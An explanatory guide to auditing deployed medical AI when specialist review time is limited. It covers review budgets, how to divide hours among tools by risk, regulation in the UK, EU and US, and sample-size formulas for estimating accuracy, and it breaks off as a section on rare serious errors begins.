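# Auditing Medical AI with Limited Specialist Time: Sample Size, Selection and Scheduling of Expert Review

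## Why specialists check medical AI and why their time is short

Medical AI is software that turns clinical data, such as a scan, a laboratory report or the audio of a consultation, into an output that a clinician or patient will act on. Hospitals, disease registries and screening programmes use it for a growing range of tasks. In the United Kingdom, 75% of radiology departments now use AI tools, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' annual workforce census, *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*.

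Medical AI makes mistakes, and for most outputs only a specialist can tell a mistake from a correct answer. Hospitals therefore need specialist review, in which a qualified clinician or trained expert judges whether an AI output was correct or acceptable. These reviewers are the same people whose workload hospitals hope to reduce with AI, and they have patients waiting. An audit is an attempt to learn as much as possible about an AI system from the few reviews they have time for.

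### What there is to check

Image findings make up the largest group of outputs. By December 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, had cleared 1,016 devices that use AI, and 777 of them were for radiology (Chow, Lee and Wu, *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, 2025). A radiology tool might mark a suspected nodule on a lung scan or score a mammogram for suspicion of cancer. Other programs classify text. A cancer registry, such as British Columbia's, can use a language model to sort pathology reports by the tumour they describe. Ambient scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Prescription-renewal systems determine whether a patient may continue a medicine without seeing a doctor first.

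A lay person can check little more than the form of these outputs. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a case in which an endocrinologist looks at a thyroid nodule on ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, while the AI tool rates it highly suspicious of cancer. Someone without training in thyroid ultrasound can't tell which is more likely to be right. A drafted note can read well even though it omits the patient's statement that the chest pain came on at rest. A renewal for a drug that the kidneys clear looks routine to a reader who doesn't know to ask for the last kidney test.

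An audit often needs a specialist in a particular area of the field. Most radiologists concentrate on one or two body systems, and the Royal College of Radiologists notes that a gastrointestinal radiologist is unlikely to be able to cover fully for a neuroradiologist. Specialty training in radiology took an average of 5.8 years in 2021–25, after medical school, so a hospital cannot train extra reviewers at short notice.

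### Sign-off and audit

The usual safeguard is sign-off, in which the treating clinician accepts, edits or rejects each output before using it. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls this "human in the loop", and uses "human on the loop" where the software acts first and staff review selected actions afterwards. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before use. AI scribes depend on sign-off more than most products. In Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation does not count as a medical device because a clinician reviews the summary, according to *One note in three* (2026), a study of three scribes in clinical use.

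In an audit, specialists score a sample of outputs against the best available answers, usually after clinicians have already acted on the outputs. NHS England requires hospitals that use AI scribes to keep auditing their clinical documentation, in addition to obtaining the signature.

The signing clinician is rushed because they are in the middle of a clinic. In the thyroid case, accepting the AI's warning takes a moment, while overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and being liable if the nodule turns out to be cancer. Having more to review makes this worse. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which covers an AI coach that patients use between therapy sessions, warns that requiring clinicians to review every message will exhaust them and cause errors. Ad hoc review is also inadequate because it is likely to miss important kinds of failure.

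Clinicians under pressure are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Explanations attached to the output do not reliably help. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* cites research in which clinicians often failed to identify flawed or biased models even when they had explanatory tools. AI-drafted notes bring a related problem, because people reading a draft tend to check what is on the page rather than look for what is missing. *Beyond Time Saved* proposes that clinicians write their own short version of about 1 note in 20 before opening the AI's version, because comparing the two reveals omissions that routine review misses.

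Finally, sign-off doesn't measure the error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong. A hospital can count how often clinicians edit or reject an output, but that count depends on clinicians' vigilance as much as on the software. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafted notes contain a serious error and clinicians correct 40 of them. The edit log shows 4%, but the true error rate is 10%. If the clinicians then get busier and correct only 20, the log shows 2% and the software appears to have improved. The hospital can find the missed errors only by having reviewers check notes that clinicians accepted.

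### The vocabulary of an audit

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (March 2026) separates three activities. Evaluation assesses an AI device before or at the point of deployment to confirm that it performs as expected, as when a hospital tries a chest X-ray tool on last year's films before switching it on. Auditing is structured, periodic review of outputs against a reference standard, such as radiologists rescoring 200 of the tool's results every quarter. Monitoring is continuous or routine observation of performance and safety indicators to detect change over time. A weekly chart of how often the tool raises a flag is one example, and it takes no specialist time until the rate changes. The College leaves the frequency and sample size of audits to local governance meetings, so each department has to work them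 out itself.

The reference standard is the judgment or later finding that auditors treat as correct. The College prefers a pathology result or the patient's final outcome, and accepts the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging where neither exists. In one of the College's example protocols, auditors compare the AI with the original radiology report and send only the disagreements to an expert. This saves a lot of specialist time, but if the AI and the radiologist both missed the same collapsed lung, auditors record the case as a correct negative.

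An invented example illustrates most of the remaining terms. Radiologists review 1,000 chest X-rays that an AI tool has checked for pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse).

| | Pneumothorax present | Pneumothorax absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags it | 45 | 38 | 83 |
| AI does not flag it | 5 | 912 | 917 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the AI catches, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears, here 912 of 950, or 96%. The AI is wrong 43 times in total, an error rate of 4.3%. That rate can mislead, because a tool that never flagged anything would have an error rate of only 5% but would miss every patient with a pneumothorax.

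The share of flags that are correct also depends on prevalence. In the table, just over half are correct. If only 1% of patients had a pneumothorax, the same AI, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would produce about 9 correct flags and 40 false ones per 1,000 films.

The 90% sensitivity was estimated from only 50 patients with the condition. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true values compatible with the sample at that level of confidence, is about 79% to 96%. The specificity was estimated from 950 patients without the condition, so its interval is much narrower, about 95% to 97%. Radiologists had to read 1,000 films to find the 50 patients with the condition, which is why auditing AI for rare conditions takes so much of their time.

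Drift is a change in an AI system's performance over time, caused by new patients, equipment, practice or software. The College's guidance describes a breast screening site where the AI tool's recall rate tripled after a routine software upgrade to the mammography system, so that it flagged nearly half of all studies. The upgrade had altered the contrast and processing of the images, and setting a new threshold for the upgraded system solved the problem. Staff could hardly overlook a change of that size, but they might miss a smaller drop in performance. If the tool in the table began to catch 40 of the 50 cases instead of 45, its flags would fall from 83 to 78 per 1,000 films, which would not stand out on a weekly chart. Even a repeat audit would leave some doubt, since with 50 cases each time, chance alone could easily produce such a gap.

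### The shortage

The most detailed figures are for UK radiology. The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that the country lacks 2,313 full-time-equivalent consultant radiologists, 32% of the number it needs, and forecasts a 40% shortfall by 2030. The College campaigns for more posts, and its estimates depend on its own view of what safe care requires. The trend is harder to dispute. Over the past five years, the number of complex scans has grown by 5.9% a year, while the consultant workforce has grown by 3.9%. Small acute hospitals have the largest average shortfall, at 43%, compared with 30% in teaching hospitals. They also rely most on locums, temporary doctors who generally do less audit work, so checking AI may fall to very few permanent staff.

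AI has not yet saved these departments time overall. Among clinical directors whose departments use AI for image interpretation, 13% said it had reduced the workload and 15% said it had increased it. One radiologist said in the census that AI slows down stroke reporting because someone has to check each output and then often explain why it is wrong.

The evidence for pathologists is thinner. The Royal College of Pathologists (2025) invited 9,539 people to its workforce census, and 31% responded. It found that 47% of pathologists are 50 or older. *The Pathologist* reports from the same census that 40% plan to cut their hours within five years and that only 5% of respondents say their service meets all clinical demand within contracted hours. People under strain may have been more likely to respond. But the Royal College of Pathologists' *The pathology workforce* also reports vacancy rates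 of 10–12% and rising, and says requests for histopathology (the examination of tissue under the microscope) have grown by an average of about 4.5% a year since 2007, a rate that doubles the work in about 16 years.

In 2024, the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) projected that the United States would be short of between 13,500 and 86,000 physicians across all specialties by 2036. The Health Resources and Services Administration, a federal agency, expects a shortage of 187,130 in 2037, more than twice the top of the AAMC's range, according to *The National Physician Shortage*. These projections differ too much to be used for planning an audit, but both organizations expect a shortage.

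The work displaced by an hour of AI review depends on which task the hour is taken from. British consultant radiologists spend 48% of their time reporting scans, 16% in meetings where specialists from several disciplines plan a patient's treatment, and 10% advising the doctors who refer patients to them. Taking an hour from reporting adds to delays in England, where nearly one million scan results took longer than a month, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years*. About four-fifths of clinical directors know of patients whose condition worsened because of delays caused by radiology staff shortages.

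Time for audit could also come from the part of the contract set aside for work outside direct patient care, where audit normally belongs. For the median consultant radiologist, that allowance fell from eight hours a week in 2015 to six in 2025. The College considers six hours the minimum a doctor needs to stay licensed, which leaves no time for training juniors or for clinical governance. One hour of AI review a week would use a sixth of that allowance.

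### How hospitals check AI now

Systematic checking is rare. Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists between April and June 2024, 10 in Europe and 6 in the United States. Ten were not monitoring AI at all, mostly because their projects were still in early validation and had not reached routine care. The most common method was to go back and compare the AI's results with the radiologists' reports by hand. This is simple but slow, and most of those who had done it did so once, before deployment. Only one participant described using language-processing software to extract diagnoses from the reports and find disagreements automatically.

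The most frequent complaint was a lack of allocated time and resources. Some participants had hours for AI in their job plans, but others did not, and one of them said, "I had to do it voluntarily without getting paid for this work". Several were sceptical of a popular shortcut, an on-screen button for radiologists to agree or disagree with the AI. Some colleagues never press it, and one interviewee said, "you often click the errors rather than the normals". The clicks can therefore supply useful examples of failure but not an error rate.

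Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common any practice is, but the researchers chose people with experience of or an interest in AI, so ordinary departments probably do less checking. This is consistent with a 2022 survey they cite, in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's diagnostic accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a short news item from November 2026, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments but doesn't name the review's authors or journal. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. The headline goes further than this finding, because a hospital may have an oversight process that its published study doesn't mention. Such an omission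 is quite plausible, since Evans (2026) notes that the guidelines researchers follow when reporting on clinical decision software have limitations in how they cover the involvement of health professionals.

Figures for American hospitals are less extreme. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, a systematic review, reports that 47.4% of hospitals do not assess the accuracy of their AI and 51.4% have no protocol for assessing bias. Around half therefore do some assessment, though a single check before launch could count as assessing accuracy. *From Algorithm to Bedside* states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated and that this work is rarely funded. Manufacturers are legally required to monitor their products after sale, but one of the interviewed radiologists had received no monitoring suggestions from the vendor and had no channel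 for feedback.

### How much to ask of clinicians

W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks regulators rely too much on individual clinicians. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of Price's argument, national rules and hospital governance both leave the final check to clinicians at the bedside, most of whom have neither the expertise nor the time for it. Some flaws are also impossible for a doctor to notice from one X-ray and one score. For example, one algorithm learned to detect pneumonia partly from features of the hospital where its developers trained it, and it failed at other hospitals.

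Price concludes that, for now, hospitals and regulators should give clinicians who stay in the loop clear and limited roles, with training and continuing support, so that oversight does not displace their other duties or give them a task they are likely to fail. In the longer run, Price argues, regulators should test AI systems as independent tools that can work with minimal supervision, and experts should spot-check random samples once the systems are in use. Price expects the greatest benefit in places with few specialists, where careful oversight of every case is least realistic.

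One reason to keep clinicians in the loop is that their sign-off can stop a wrong result before it reaches the patient, whereas an audit finds errors only afterwards, sometimes months later. The treating clinician also knows things about the patient that the software may not, and Price accepts that adjusting for the particular situation is part of what clinicians do. Several of the radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed saw checking the AI as part of their duty of care and did not want vendors to assess their own products.

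These positions are closer than they look, because neither requires the same rule for every output. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* proposes that oversight should follow clinical risk, so that an audit afterwards may be enough for administrative tasks, while diagnoses, treatments and decisions that software carries out itself need stronger checks beforehand. That seems right, and it fits Price's call for limited roles better than requiring a signature on every output does. Hospitals would still need specialists, because the less they rely on sign-off, the more they depend on random spot-checks, which experts still carry out in Price's scheme.

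## Counting and securing the specialist hours for an audit

Hospitals that rely on experts' spot-checks need to secure the experts' time. The review budget is the number of specialist reviews that this time allows in a given period. It's worth working out before the rest of the audit plan, because a hospital that chooses its sample size first may find that nobody has time to review the sample.

### The calculation

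The budget starts from the hours that the department grants, converted to minutes. Set-up comes off the top: reviewers have to agree on what counts as an error, practise with the scoring form and get access to the cases, and someone has to write up the result. The remainder is divided by the specialist time that each case uses:

cases audited = (minutes granted − set-up minutes) ÷ (minutes per review × readers per case + average adjudication minutes per case)

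Adjudication is the procedure for reaching one final judgment when reviewers disagree. It usually takes another specialist's time, so it belongs in the same budget.

Suppose a department grants 25 hours a year, or about half an hour a week. If we ignore set-up and adjudication for now, that gives 1,500 minutes for review.

| Minutes per review | Cases audited, one reader each | Cases audited, three readers each |
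|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 500 |
| 5 | 300 | 100 |
| 10 | 150 | 50 |

If three specialists review each case instead of one, 25 hours of their combined time covers a third as many cases, though the number of reviews stays the same. Whether the extra readers are worth that loss depends mainly on how often specialists disagree about the output being audited.

The deductions make a large difference. Suppose set-up takes 3 of the 25 hours, leaving 1,320 minutes. Two specialists each spend five minutes reading every case. They disagree on one case in five, and a third specialist takes ten minutes to settle each disagreement, which adds an average of two minutes per case. Each case therefore takes 12 minutes of specialist time, so the department can audit 110 cases, compared with the 300 it would get by dividing 25 hours by five minutes.

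The formula can also give the hours needed for a chosen number of cases. Auditing 300 cases on the same terms would take 60 hours of reading and adjudication plus 3 hours of set-up, so the request to whoever approves the job plans should be for 63 hours.

Auditors should use the mean time per review to estimate how many cases specialists can cover, because a few slow cases can use up much of the time. If 16 reviews in a pilot of 20 take 4 minutes each and the other 4 take 20 minutes each, the median is 4 minutes and the mean is 7.2. An estimate based on the median would be 375 cases in 25 hours, but the specialists would have time for only about 208.

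### How long a review takes and what it costs

Published timings vary with the output and with the reviewer's task. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, report that clinicians averaged 10 minutes to evaluate one AI-written summary of a patient's records. Each summary covered three to five earlier visits, and the clinicians scored it on nine attributes, including accuracy and thoroughness. (An automated judge filled in the same form in 22 seconds, for about 5 cents.)

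The best figures for visit notes come from *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), which tested an AI scribe made by Canvas Medical. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours over five months. For each case, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five AI drafts, chose the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that software could use to score later drafts. The average was 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric. Judging a single note against its transcript is a smaller task and should usually take less time.

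Rejected work pushed that average up. The clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, but only a little over half passed the test, which was to consistently score the clinician's best note above the worst. The 919 hours average about 9.5 minutes per rubric written, so the failed attempts nearly doubled the time per usable rubric. An ordinary audit also loses time when a reviewer opens a case and finds that the recording is missing or the scan is unreadable.

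The clinicians' own estimates ranged from 5 to 30 minutes per case. According to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), a companion paper, the slower cases included long behavioural health conversations and oncology cases with detailed medication and treatment plans. Half of the clinicians who answered a survey said they became faster with practice and half said they did not, so a hospital shouldn't plan on its reviewers speeding up.

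Timings for images are harder to transfer to an audit. At Mayo Clinic, imaging specialists correct an AI tool's outline of the arteries that supply the brain before anyone makes a 3D model from it. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports a median turnaround of 19 minutes when the AI had produced an outline and 44 minutes when it had failed and the specialists had to start from scratch. Correcting an outline takes longer than judging it, and turnaround may include waiting. The one-minute row in the table assumes a yes-or-no question about a single X-ray, with the film and the AI's result already open on the screen. A CT scan with hundreds of slices would take longer. Because the range is so wide, a department is better off timing 20 of its own reviews than borrowing a figure.

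Shah and colleagues priced their reviewers' time at $100 an hour, or $29.50 per accepted rubric. At that rate, a ten-minute review costs about $17 and the whole 25-hour budget costs $2,500. The rate is probably too low for many hospital audits. A primary care community helped to organise these reviewers, whereas a hospital that has to buy cover for a neuroradiologist is likely to pay more and may not find cover.

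Review time can also be compared with the time that the AI saves. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts Microsoft's advertised saving of five minutes per consultation for its scribe with measured savings of under a minute. In a before-and-after study of 332 physicians using another product, time spent on each note fell by 57 seconds. At that rate, a ten-minute review takes as long as the AI saves on 10 or 11 notes. If a hospital audits 1% of its notes, review time averages 6 seconds per note written, about a tenth of the saving. If it audits 10%, the average rises to a minute, slightly more than the AI saves.

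### Dividing the hours among tools

A hospital with several AI tools has to divide its specialist hours among them, and dividing them in proportion to use works badly. Mayo Clinic's radiology department, for example, uses 17 algorithms developed by its own staff, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. One, which measures body composition on CT scans, accounts for nearly four-fifths of the runs, while three others each run three or four times a week. Reviewers who picked runs at random would spend most of their time on body composition and almost never see the rarely used tools.

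Mayo reserves its specialists for work that software cannot do. Its daily monitoring consists largely of automatic alerts to IT staff about crashes and memory problems, plus error reports from users. Each week the team looks at charts showing how often each algorithm ran and failed, and whether the incoming scans have changed. Once a year, the team reviews each algorithm individually, asking users for feedback and looking for patterns in the accumulated failures.

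The weekly counts showed that two algorithms had stopped running. In one case, someone had renamed a type of MRI series, so the scans no longer reached the software. Finding this took no specialist review. The artery tool's failures were harder to explain and had looked unrelated when users reported them one by one. The annual review showed that most came from a new type of CT scanner, and further analysis traced them to very large images and very thin slices. The team stopped sending such scans to the tool and began work on a new model.

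Mayo also gets some accuracy data from ordinary work. For three algorithms it saves the outlines that staff have corrected, so comparing them with the AI's originals shows where the AI went wrong without extra reading time. For most of the other tools, the team learns of a wrong result only if a user reports it. Cook and colleagues give neither staff hours nor error rates for the 17 algorithms, so their account is a good model for layering the work, but another hospital can't use it to estimate how much time to set aside.

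The Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to match the depth and frequency of audits to clinical risk. It recommends regular review for tools that detect acute findings such as pneumothorax and lighter review for low-risk tools, partly so that checking doesn't cancel out the time AI saves. The College doesn't specify how many hours this requires. A hypothetical hospital might have ten tools and 100 specialist hours a year, with each review taking five minutes and set-up already covered.

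| Group | Tools | Hours per tool | Reviews per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (for example, detecting a collapsed lung) | 3 | 22 | 264 |
| Medium risk (for example, drafting visit notes) | 3 | 7 | 84 |
| Low risk (for example, reducing noise in images) | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Reserve for unplanned checks | – | 9 in total | 108 in total |

An equal split would have given every tool 120 reviews. Twelve reviews are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they can reveal that a tool is failing badly, and automatic counts can cover the rest of the year. The reserve is for events such as a scanner upgrade. Risk should also include the chance that nobody would notice an error. A surgeon will look closely at an outline before operating from it, but a patient may be sent home after a "normal" result.

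In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, Coleman and Pencina (2025) would concentrate the effort further. They would add AI-specific surveillance only where a device's outputs are unpredictable, meaning that they can differ for identical inputs, and an error could cause meaningful harm. Other devices would stay under the ordinary safety rules. The paper is a policy position published by the Paragon Health Institute, a free-market think tank in the United States, and Coleman and Pencina did not test their proposal in hospitals.

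For devices that keep learning from new data, Coleman and Pencina propose repeating the manufacturer's original tests at intervals that lengthen as long as the results hold up. This would save a lot of specialist time, since experts have already labelled the test cases. For devices with randomness built into their programming, such as those based on language models, they propose collecting errors and safety events from patient records during normal use.

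The weakness of the proposal is its definition of unpredictability. A program that always gives the same answer to the same image can still fail when the images change. The breast screening tool whose recall rate tripled after a mammography upgrade could have been consistent in this sense, because the upgrade changed the images it received. Rerunning the manufacturer's old test images would probably have missed the problem. Coleman and Pencina do allow for further tests with a hospital's own data, which look essential for hospitals with changing equipment. Potential harm is a sound basis for dividing the specialist hours, but consistency on identical images is a poor reason to give a high-risk tool no specialist review.

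### Where the hours can come from

The most dependable source of hours is protected time, which a specialist's job plan reserves for audit alone. Local specialists know the hospital's patients and scanners, and they gain nothing from a flattering result. In *Physician-Centered Monitoring of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Siontis, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue that physicians must have a central role in monitoring because they notice context-dependent failures that automated checks miss. But they don't propose a number of hours or a source of funds, and without those the work falls to volunteers, as it did for some of the radiologists Chow and colleagues interviewed. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends making one person responsible for monitoring and for reporting regularly to the clinical director, which at least gives someone the job of asking for the hours.

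Less specialised staff can do a first pass. Mayo's imaging specialists, who are trained to correct outlines, check the output of four algorithms before a clinician sees it. In an audit, a trained radiographer might screen 300 cases and refer 60 doubtful ones to a radiologist. The radiologist should also read a random tenth of the 240 passed cases to estimate how many errors the radiographer missed. These 84 reviews would take 7 hours at five minutes each, compared with 25 hours for all 300. Each error found in the 24 sampled cases represents about ten among the 240, so even one or two would be a reason to reconsider the first pass. The method suits visible faults, such as an outline that spills over the edge of an organ, but works much less well for the thyroid nodule in the previous section, where recognising the AI's mistake takes a specialist's training.

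*One note in three*, the study of AI scribes, used even less clinician time. The audit covered 565 notes, but clinicians judged only a few of the reported failures. One clinician judged 21 and upheld 20, and the other judged 12 and upheld them all. With samples this small, the margin of error is wide, and 20 out of 21 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 77% to 99%.

Vendors can also supply reviewers and have the money to pay them, but they have a conflict of interest because they benefit if the reviewers are lenient or are given easy cases. Canvas Medical paid for the clinicians' work in the study of its own scribe. Four authors were company employees or contractors, and the other five were among the clinicians who evaluated the scribe. Shah and colleagues declare all of this, and their timings are still useful, but a hospital should be more cautious about a vendor's quality scores.

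A hospital can reduce the problem by drawing the sample itself, writing the definition of an error and having its own specialist reread some of the cases without seeing the vendor's verdicts. If the vendor's reviewers read 200 cases and the hospital's specialist rereads 40 of them, the hospital uses a fifth of the specialist time it would need to read them all, and can see whether the vendor's reviewers are more forgiving than its own specialist.

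Registries let hospitals pool what they learn. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry compares AI results with radiologists' reports at participating sites and shows each site how its figures differ from the others'. The Royal College of Radiologists keeps a simpler registry of which NHS organisations use which tools, so a department can find others with the same product and exchange findings. The College also publishes audit templates that save some set-up time. Coleman and Pencina want a larger registry to which hospitals would voluntarily send summary data about a device, and which would alert the manufacturer and the FDA to problems.

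A registry lets hospitals pool the results of small audits, though each hospital still has to review its own cases. If five hospitals each review 60 outputs of the same tool in the same way, they have 300 between them. However, the pooled figure describes the tool's average performance, and a fault that affects only the hospital with the new scanner still has to be detected from that hospital's 60. Registries that rely on radiologists' reports also can't detect cases that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

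### What small hospitals and private practices can manage

Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, told an agency panel on AI that he did not believe any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Experts* (2025). KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reported that auditing two models at Stanford for fairness and reliability took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months. One person could do 115 hours of work in about three weeks, so most of the delay must have come from something else, perhaps waiting for data and for other people.

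Small organisations can still run a useful audit by asking a narrower question. The simplest audit in the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance is to collect every X-ray the AI flagged over a set period and check whether each flag was correct. In the invented pneumothorax example from the previous section, the AI flagged 83 of 1,000 films. At one minute each, a radiologist could check those in under an hour and a half. This measures the share of flags that are correct, but not how many cases the AI missed. The College considers targeted manual review an acceptable smaller-scale substitute for departments that lack the software to analyse reports automatically.

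Practices with somewhat better software can do more. In *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*, Hall (2026) interviewed Nina Kottler, a radiologist and the chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies. Kottler recommends using a language model to extract the findings from radiologists' reports and compare them with the AI's results. A radiologist then reviews a subset of the agreements as well as the disagreements, and the practice extrapolates from these to all its cases. Kottler calls this "absolutely doable" in private practice. As an executive of an AI company, she has an incentive to be optimistic, but she also says that the comparison alone does not give sensitivity or specificity.

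Checking whether a tool works equally well for patients of different ages and ethnic groups requires enough cases in every group, which is too much work for one small site. The Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to join national or multicentre studies instead of attempting this alone. A small hospital can also limit the work by using fewer tools, since 25 hours a year is enough to check two tools properly but would allow very little checking of each if there were ten.

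### Who has to monitor and who pays

As of late 2026, the main rules in the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States do not set a sample size for hospital audits or a minimum amount of reviewer time. They also do not fund the work, so the hospital or practice ends up paying unless its contract with the vendor provides otherwise.

In the United Kingdom, manufacturers are legally responsible for surveillance of their devices after sale, in proportion to the risk, for as long as the devices are in use. Hospitals are responsible for local monitoring, and the NHS clinical risk management standard DCB0160 requires them to confirm that the manufacturer has a proper surveillance system. Since October 2024, radiation safety regulations have also required hospitals to keep an inventory, including the version in use, of software that helps interpret X-rays, CT scans and other images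 made with ionising radiation. The Royal College of Radiologists, whose professional guidance is not law, calls funding essential but does not say who should provide it.

**European Union.** The AI Act places duties on hospitals as "deployers" of high-risk AI, but most medical AI does not yet fall under them. This year's postponement moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, last updated October 2026). Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* confirms that the later date covers medical devices and diagnostic tests. Until then, manufacturers still have surveillance duties under the EU's medical device law.

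The European Commission's *Article 26* will require a hospital, once the rules apply, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must monitor the system according to the manufacturer's instructions, and suspend its use and report the matter if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. The article doesn't define "necessary support" in hours and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Since monitoring follows the manufacturer's instructions, they could in effect determine part of the hospital's workload, so it makes sense to read them before buying. Hospitals must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. A hospital that audits once a year should keep them longer, or it may have no logs left from the first half of the year.

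*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the dates, also requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where existing product law is protective enough to replace parts of the AI Act. This may reduce paperwork for device manufacturers but is unlikely to help hospitals much, because Article 26 is not among the articles the Commission may limit.

In the United States, the FDA's powers are mainly over manufacturers, which must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the agency can also order a manufacturer to study a device already on the market, for example when the device is likely to have serious health consequences. According to Coleman and Pencina, the FDA has acknowledged that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance significantly. In draft guidance from January 2025, it encouraged manufacturers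 to submit plans for monitoring performance, but as of September 2025 it did not generally require them. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (2024) notes that some software hospitals buy, such as billing systems, is outside the FDA's remit.

American hospitals get more direct advice from the Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. Their joint guidance of September 2025 recommends that hospitals monitor AI tools after deployment and put more effort into those closest to decisions about patients. The guidance is voluntary, and it too leaves each hospital to decide how many reviews to do and how many hours to give reviewers.

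A hospital's leverage over who pays for specialist hours is greatest before it signs a contract with the vendor. The Royal College of Radiologists' list of questions for suppliers includes whether they support local audits and whether they recheck performance after software updates. A hospital could also have the vendor pay for a fixed number of specialist hours each year, while the hospital chooses the reviewers and the cases.

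## Turning the audit question into a sample size

The number of reviews a hospital needs depends on what it wants to learn. Thirty are usually enough to detect a tool that is wrong a third of the time, but showing that a tool matches the hospital's specialists can take more than a thousand. Riley warns in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that many studies testing prediction models on new data are too small to give reliable answers, and advises researchers to calculate the sample size for their own model and setting instead of relying on a rule of thumb.

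Auditors usually want to know how accurate the AI is, whether a serious error is rarer than some limit, or whether the AI is as good as the specialists. Each question has its own sample-size formula, which requires a random sample of the outputs the question is about.

### How accurate is the system?

To estimate accuracy, auditors choose a margin of error, h, and calculate

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h²

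where n is the number of reviews and p is the accuracy they expect. The formula comes from the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), which describes how much the result would vary from one random sample to the next. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the result. Setting that distance equal to h and solving for n gives the number of reviews.

If a hospital expects a tool to be right 95% of the time and wants to know the figure to within 2 points, specialists need to review 457 outputs. A margin of 1 point requires 1,825, because halving the margin quadruples the number of reviews. At five minutes per review, these audits would take 38 and 152 hours, so even the smaller one exceeds the 25-hour budget in the previous section. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) suggests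 that a margin of 5 points either side is generally precise enough. That takes only 73 reviews, or about six hours, but a range of 90% to 100% is of little use if the hospital would switch the tool off at 92%.

The expected accuracy can come from a pilot or from the developer's published results. A wrong estimate changes the precision, so if the tool turns out to be 90% accurate, 457 reviews give a margin of 2.8 points instead of 2.

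Auditors of patient records have long used the same arithmetic. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a reporting guideline, quotes a Swedish study whose researchers expected preventable harm in about 5% of hospital admissions and wanted to measure it to within 1 percentage point. The formula gives 1,825 admissions, and they chose 2,000. They also drew extra records because they expected 10% to be missing or incomplete. An AI audit should allow for unusable cases too. If one case in ten will be unusable, getting 457 usable reviews means drawing 508 cases.

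The formula becomes unreliable for small samples and for results close to 0% or 100%. If reviewers find 3 errors in 100 outputs, the simple interval runs from below zero to 6.3%. Whittle and colleagues recommend correcting this with the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two successes and two failures to the data before calculating. For the same sample, the corrected interval runs from just under 1% to about 9%.

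Cases also have to be independent of one another. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) covers an AI tool's decisions at 1,144 locations in tissue images, but the images came from only five patients, so the study makes no claim about new patients. A hospital has a milder version of this problem if it samples several notes from each patient or clinician. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of outputs from each patient and r is the correlation between them. With five notes per patient and a correlation of 0.2, the 457 reviews become 823. Taking one note from each patient avoids the extra reviews.

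### Is a serious error rarer than some limit?

Some errors, such as a scribe leaving out a drug allergy, are so dangerous that the hospital mainly wants to know that they are rare. If reviewers find no such errors in their sample, the hospital still needs to know how common they could be.

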